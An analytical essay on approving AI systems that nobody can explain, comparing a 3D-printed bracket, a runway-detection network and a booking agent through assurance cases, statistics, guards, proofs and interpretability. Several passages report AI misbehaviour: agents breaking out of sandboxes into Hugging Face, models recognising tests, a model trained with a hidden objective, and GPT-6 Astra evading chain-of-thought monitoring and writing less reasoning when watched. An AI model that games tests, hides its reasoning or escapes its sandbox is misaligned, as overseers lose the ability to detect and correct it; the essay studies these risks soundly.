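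### Repairing faults that appear in service

Evidence about airplanes continues to accumulate after approval. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a legal and ethical framework in which people promptly report all incidents and accidents, and investigators examine them dispassionately. The US Federal Aviation Administration can then issue an airworthiness directive, an order to correct a fault or work around it in airplanes already in service. In extreme cases it grounds the fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX in 2019.

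Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop. It shows that, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the airplanes keep flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect.

A simplified calculation with invented figures illustrates the reason. Suppose a fault causes one incident in every 100,000 flights, and one in 100 of those incidents is a crash. If nobody repaired the fault, 100 million flights would include about 1,000 incidents, ten of them crashes. If engineers instead start work after the first incident and finish the repair 50,000 flights later, the expected totals fall to 1.5 incidents and 0.015 crashes.

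Repairs can fail or introduce new faults. If each repair leaves behind an average of k faults like the original, the expected totals rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − k).

With k = 0.5, the fleet has three incidents and 0.03 crashes, which is still over 300 times fewer crashes than without repairs. As k approaches 1, the benefit disappears, because engineers replace each fault with another.

In conventional software, engineers can often find the faulty lines and see what else depends on them. But retraining a network to correct one error can change its answers on other inputs, so k is much harder to estimate. Even repairs to ordinary software can fall short when an agent is looking for gaps, as OpenAI found before the break-in at Hugging Face.

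The method also depends on minor incidents giving warning before a disaster. Commercial airplanes must be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, which makes such warnings more likely. But an AI agent with access to a whole customer database could disclose all of it in its first serious failure.

People also have to report incidents honestly. Bloomfield and Rushby recall an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise self-driving taxi. The taxi dragged the person several yards. Cruise lost its license to operate in the city, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response probably contributed to the loss.

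A report is more useful if investigators know what the system received and did. For a monitor in a driverless car, Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions at every decision where practicable. Even with these records, if the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether braking was necessary. The runway network is easier to check because, if the software withholds a position, investigators can later compare that position with the airplane's recorded one to see whether it was right.

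### How much evidence one version can gather

An airliner type can stay in service for decades, so a repair made in its third year may benefit passengers for a long time. AI models are replaced much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra three months later. Customers don't have to switch to every new model, but a company that wants to keep up might replace its model about every three months.

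Three months can produce a lot of evidence about common tasks. A booking assistant that handles 100,000 bookings a day would complete about 9 million in that time. If all were correct, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about one in 3 million on its failure rate. But the company may not find out in time whether they were correct. A customer who books in May for September may not notice a wrong date until September, by which time the company may already have replaced the model.

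There is less service data for the runway network. At an airline that makes 500 approaches a day, three months without an error would suggest a failure rate of no more than about one in 15,000 approaches. If those months were in summer, the data would not show how well the network performs at dusk in January.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that statistical guarantees of this kind depend on the configuration that people tested. To carry evidence over to a new version, developers need to know how often the two versions disagree, because

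P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the versions disagree).

If the old version is right and the new one gives the same answer, the new one is right too. Developers can run the new runway network on the stored images from all 45,000 approaches in those three months. If its answers always match the old network's, apart from tiny differences in position, the two probably disagree on fewer than one approach in 15,000, and most of the old evidence still applies.

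The drawback is that the more an update changes the network, the less of the earlier evidence applies to it. A much better network will often disagree with its predecessor, and the formula then gives a limit too high to be useful. Developers can recover some of the evidence by checking which version was right on the approaches where they disagree.

This comparison works poorly for the agent. If the new version clicks a different button, the website would respond differently, so the rest of the recorded session is no longer a valid test. Developers would have to simulate the website or repeat the task on the real one, where prices may have changed.

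Salako and Muhammad also point to statistical methods that use a driverless car's safe operation before a change as evidence about its safety afterwards. One group of results assumes that the change was an improvement. Emergent misalignment shows how that assumption could fail for a language model, which may get better at the task it was trained on while getting worse at others.

Evidence of failure may carry over more easily. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that their errors overlapped substantially, especially among larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies. A request that misled one version of the booking assistant is therefore worth trying on the next. Companies can keep every reported failure as a permanent test, but they have to leave those cases out of the training data. Otherwise, a model may pass only because it has learned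 the answers.

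## Deciding whether the evidence is enough without an explanation

When an assessor decides whether to approve the runway network, its developers may have delivered training records, test results, a list of operating limits and a plan for updates. Somebody still has to show that these justify approval. Engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the claim is that the system is safe, they call it a safety case.

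### Joining the evidence into one argument

An assurance case has the shape of a tree. At the top is the main claim, below it are the claims that support it, and at the bottom is the evidence. Suppose the main claim is that, within its operating limits, the runway network gives a wrong position on at most one approach in 10,000. The supporting claims might be:

- Engineers tested the same file that will fly.
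- They drew 30,000 independent approaches at random from the expected use.
- Their reference positions were accurate enough to reveal every wrong answer.
- The network gave no wrong positions.
- Conditions in service will match those in the test.

If all five are true, the 3/n rule supports the main claim with 95% confidence. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every step to work this way, so that the conclusion must follow if the supporting claims are true. This usually requires adding a claim that the list is complete, which here means that nothing else could have made the test misleading. Developers who can't yet support that claim should leave it in the tree as a visible gap.

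Assessors then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. The evidence may be too weak, it may have little to do with the claim, or other evidence may contradict it. To weigh a piece of evidence e, they compare how likely it would be if the claim c were true with how likely it would be if c were false. One common measure is

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

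A weight of 1 is the strongest possible support, and a weight of 0 means the evidence gives no support. A bracket too weak for the 130-newton parachute shock can't survive a pull of 156 newtons, so surviving the pull has a weight of 1. Suppose a well-behaved agent passes a safety test 99% of the time. If a badly behaved agent would pass 20% of the time, a pass has a weight of 0.66. If the badly behaved agent can recognize the test and so passes 90% of the time, the weight drops to 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating such numbers in most cases, but they think even a rough judgment of "low" or "high" helps people notice weak evidence.

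An assessor can use the same tree to judge how much a missing explanation matters, by finding the steps that need one and asking whether other evidence could support them. For the bracket, no step needs an explanation of why each strut is there, because mechanics connects the test load to the service loads.

For the network, the doubtful claim is that conditions in service will match those in the test. Random sampling covers the ordinary mix of approaches, but if the airline starts flying to a snowy airport, its engineers need either new tests or knowledge of how the network recognizes a runway. For the agent, nobody can properly support the claims that the list of harmful outcomes is complete and that the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests. Understanding why it behaved well would make it possible to support both.

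Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, trace such gaps to the assumption in older safety cases that engineers can specify a system, list its hazards and freeze its design. Developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may change the model without asking the company that uses it. Developers also often lack an agreed right answer to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. A travel company could compare its booking assistant with its human agents, but the comparison would cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to count.

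There is no agreement on how much extra testing can make up for a missing explanation. Shaw complains that software engineers have never systematically compared their ways of gaining confidence. Several positions are therefore possible on what to do when nobody can explain a system.

### Guarding what nobody understands

Where tests alone can't confirm a failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to examine the design as well, but they consider this infeasible for neural networks. They would therefore give the network little or no credit and rely on guards that engineers understand. In their shorter statement, they call this "safe use of AI" as opposed to "safe AI". They doubt that further training can make a language model dependable, because such training leaves huge numbers of defects that are individually rare.

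But a guard for open-ended work may need to be as capable as the system it guards. To stop the booking assistant from booking the wrong week, for example, a guard would have to determine which week the traveler meant. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such a guard will probably involve more AI. They would put a simpler or different guard around it, and so on, until the last guard is conventional software, which can still check only simple things.

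They would therefore also rely on resilience, which means accepting some failures and recovering from them. They say this doesn't work directly where a failure would be irreversible or have very serious consequences for society. Their position is strongest for the runway network, where other instruments can expose many errors. For the agent, it mainly limits how much anyone should risk.

### Specifying and testing in place of explaining

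Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, agrees that nobody can explain large networks and concludes that people should stop trying. He defines an explanation as a causal account of how an input produces an output. In his view, researchers instead offer interpretations, which give people a subjective sense of understanding but don't let them reliably predict the next case. He points out that engineers can't model exactly how lift keeps a jet in the air either, yet they can specify the airplane, test it and state the conditions in which it may fly.

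His proposal is stricter than it sounds, because he wants deterministic components, which follow fixed rules, at the critical steps. He describes a chatbot for an electricity company. Statistical software helps translate a customer's message into a logical formula, and a theorem prover works out whether the formula amounts to a particular request, such as cancelling a contract. A set of rules then carries out the request. If the system can't match a message to any formula, it passes the message to a person.

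Landgrebe goes too far in claiming that the result will be reliable even if some of the earlier steps are statistical. Its reliability depends on the translation being correct, as he acknowledges. If the software misreads "I don't want to cancel", the rules will cancel the contract even if they contain no errors. The runway system already has the structure he recommends, and its conventional software will still compute the wrong position if the network returns the wrong corners.

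In Landgrebe's defense, the fixed rules limit what can go wrong. The chatbot can only take the actions on its list, so testers can check each one and measure how often the translation fails. A booking assistant built this way would offer a menu of allowed bookings and could probably be approved sooner than an agent that can click on anything. Landgrebe admits that purely statistical systems are much more flexible than his hybrids.

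### Judging a system by its results

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to argue that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilizes mood. Careful trials can show that a treatment works even when nobody knows how. London likewise wants developers to validate an AI system for a specific medical task, and he warns that insisting on an explanation could lead hospitals to choose a less accurate system.

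Medicine also shows how a plausible explanation can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats died more often. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, about 8% of the patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on a placebo.

A critic can reply that a drug trial rests on more knowledge than London's examples suggest. Next year's patients will have much the same biology as the patients in the trial, and studying a pill doesn't change it. Neither assurance holds for an AI travel agent that gets a new language model every three months and can recognize tests. The acceptable level of risk also differs. If none of 3,000 patients has a serious reaction, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 for the rate of such reactions,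 which a sick person may gladly accept but an airline passenger would not.

London's defenders can answer that he asks only for evidence about one task in one setting. Read this way, his argument supports approving the runway network for the conditions in which developers tested it, as long as tests can confirm that its failure rate is tolerable. It offers little support for approving the agent for any task a user thinks of.

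### Proving safety against a model of the world

Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI", an approach David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, want proof instead of a trial. The approach needs a mathematical model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will have only acceptable effects. People have to understand the model and the statement, but not the network.

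Some properties can be proved with a simple model. A bank's limits on charges are enough to prove the most the booking assistant can spend in a day, but a proof that travelers get the trips they wanted would need a model that includes the travelers.

A proof also doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. OpenAI believed its sandboxes were separate before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A model based on that belief would have omitted the software service the sandboxes shared, so a proof that the agents could not communicate would have been valid for the model but not for the real sandboxes.

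Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, because it can be deliberately pessimistic and allow for everything engineers can't rule out. This makes the guarantee more reliable, but a system that has to be safe in every case the model allows for may be allowed to do very little. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals speculative. That seems fair for the agent as a whole, although engineers can already prove narrow properties, such as a spending limit or some of the responses of a small collision-avoidance network.

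### Looking inside a network as inspectors look inside a part

Inspectors can check a bracket for cracks without explaining its shape, as long as their method finds that kind of defect at a known rate. A common aerospace standard requires 95% confidence that the method finds at least 90% of cracks of the critical size. Inspectors can meet it by finding all of 29 known cracks, for the same reason that 29 specimens are enough to set a B-basis strength.

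Interpretability research could serve the same purpose for networks. Landgrebe reports a good example. Researchers mapped which parts of a photograph mattered most to a network's answer, and found that the network recognized horses partly by a note printed on many of the pictures. When they put the note on pictures of cars, the network classified the cars as horses. A test score won't reveal this fault if the test photographs carry the same note. The example counts against Landgrebe's view that interpretations are useless for technical systems, because the maps exposed a serious fault without explaining the whole network.

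How often such methods miss a fault is harder to say. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, using several methods including interpretability, and the team without that access failed. Three successes out of three are encouraging, but they show only that the detection rate is at least 37%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic's internal method for detecting evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview missed most of the cases visible in the text.

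Inspectors also know what a crack is, but nobody can define as clearly what deception looks like in a network's weights or internal signals. This makes it hard to build the equivalent of 29 known cracks.

Developers already use inspection of this kind to monitor models in use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on its models' internal activity for every token the models produce and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The investigators matter because even a good detector of rare events raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one response in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of the dangerous responses but flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million responses, it would raise 90 correct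 alarms and almost 10,000 false ones.

### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

The easiest way to examine a language model's reasoning is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this had become less reliable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of "a substantial decrease" for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models.

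Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether models could change their written reasoning when told to. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When researchers told Astra they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning at all.

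OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be confined mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. In its tests overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as Sol.

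The number of flags in that last result depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of the misbehavior monitors detect. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but monitors caught half as much of it, the number of flags would also fall by half. Monitors can look at actions as well as reasoning, so this may not be what happened, but an assessor can't rule it out from the count alone.

Inspecting a bracket doesn't make its cracks harder to see, but penalizing a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning might make its problems harder to detect. The model could learn to leave out the incriminating words and keep the behavior. OpenAI therefore recommends that the automated graders used in training not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

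The problem continued with the next release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and expects the method soon to have little value where it matters most. When OpenAI launched the first Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said more broadly that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). For now, finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning is useful evidence, but it can't fill the gap in the agent's assurance case.

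### What companies and governments now ask for

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI adopted a version of this idea after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it will be hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

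The procedure includes a search for defeaters. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the people running the training have to respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not use of the finished model. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

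The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list of safeguards but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the reliance on listing risks, the same gap that Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to mark in the tree. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case of an incomplete list at OpenAI. Employees' use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests before partly restoring it.

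A company that writes and approves its own safety case also has an interest in the result. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze the internals of models during training. These are the claims that most need an explanation. But the assessors have much less access than employees, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

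OpenAI has since proposed that every company should show that its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model, and the proposal reportedly leaves open who would enforce it.

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider can sell a system it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must show that the system meets requirements for risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For most uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself. Independent bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need outside review. Users must be able to interpret the system's output well enough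 to use it properly, but nobody has to explain how the weights produce it. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the provider specified the change in advance. These duties will not apply before December 2027.

None of our three cases fits this procedure well. The runway network would come under aviation rules, for which EASA is still preparing proposals, and a booking assistant would probably not count as high-risk. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but these duties don't include a conformity assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet them. It covers OpenAI's released models and, for the risk that a model might get around human oversight, some that the company uses only internally.

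Illinois has added an audit law, SB 315. An audit can show whether a developer ran the tests it promised and kept the records it describes, but it can't enable those tests to find a fault that nobody knows how to look for.

### A verdict on each case

The table compares the evidence for the bracket, for the runway network as a cross-check in clear weather, and for the agent as a general-purpose product.

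| | Bracket | Runway network | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Frozen, and metallurgy shows which settings matter | Well documented, but the same process can produce different networks | The applicant may never see the training records |
| Tests | A few tests, which mechanics extends to other loads | A random sample can limit the rate of common failures | No stable list of tasks, and the model may recognize tests |
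| Margins | Surviving a larger load implies surviving a smaller one | Tests in thicker fog help, but don't cover easier conditions | Useful mainly for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Limits | Simple tools can check load, temperature and age | Other instruments can check most conditions | Spending caps and permissions work, but no simple program can check intent |
| Changes | Engineers know what to retest | Developers can compare versions on stored images | A new model is in effect a new product |
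| What an explanation would add | Nothing the approval needs | Predictions for conditions nobody tested | A reason to expect the same behavior outside tests |
| Verdict | Approve | Approve as a cross-check only | Do not approve for general use |

Engineers should approve the bracket because every step in its assurance case has support without a design rationale. If the producer kept poor records or used strength data from another printing process, engineers should reject it, even with an explanation of why each strut is there.

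An airline that makes 500 approaches a day could collect 30,000 test approaches for the runway network in 60 days, although it should spread them over all the seasons in which it plans to use the system. Even if the network passed, the airline might see a wrong position every 20 days. That rate is tolerable while the pilots can see the runway and other instruments can expose the error, but not in fog with no backup. A guard that caught 999 of every 1,000 wrong positions would still let through one wrong position in ten million approaches, far more often than the billion-hour target allows.

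The general-purpose agent fails because two claims in its assurance case lack support, and more tests or better records would not provide it. A company can still approve a narrow version. Suppose its booking assistant handles 100,000 bookings a year, gets one in 1,000 wrong and can spend at most $700 on each booking. The company would lose up to $70,000 a year on wrong tickets, which it can compare with what the assistant saves. If the assistant can also email passport details to hotels, a mistake could expose those details, which is worse than wasting a ticket, so a person should approve each message before it is sent.
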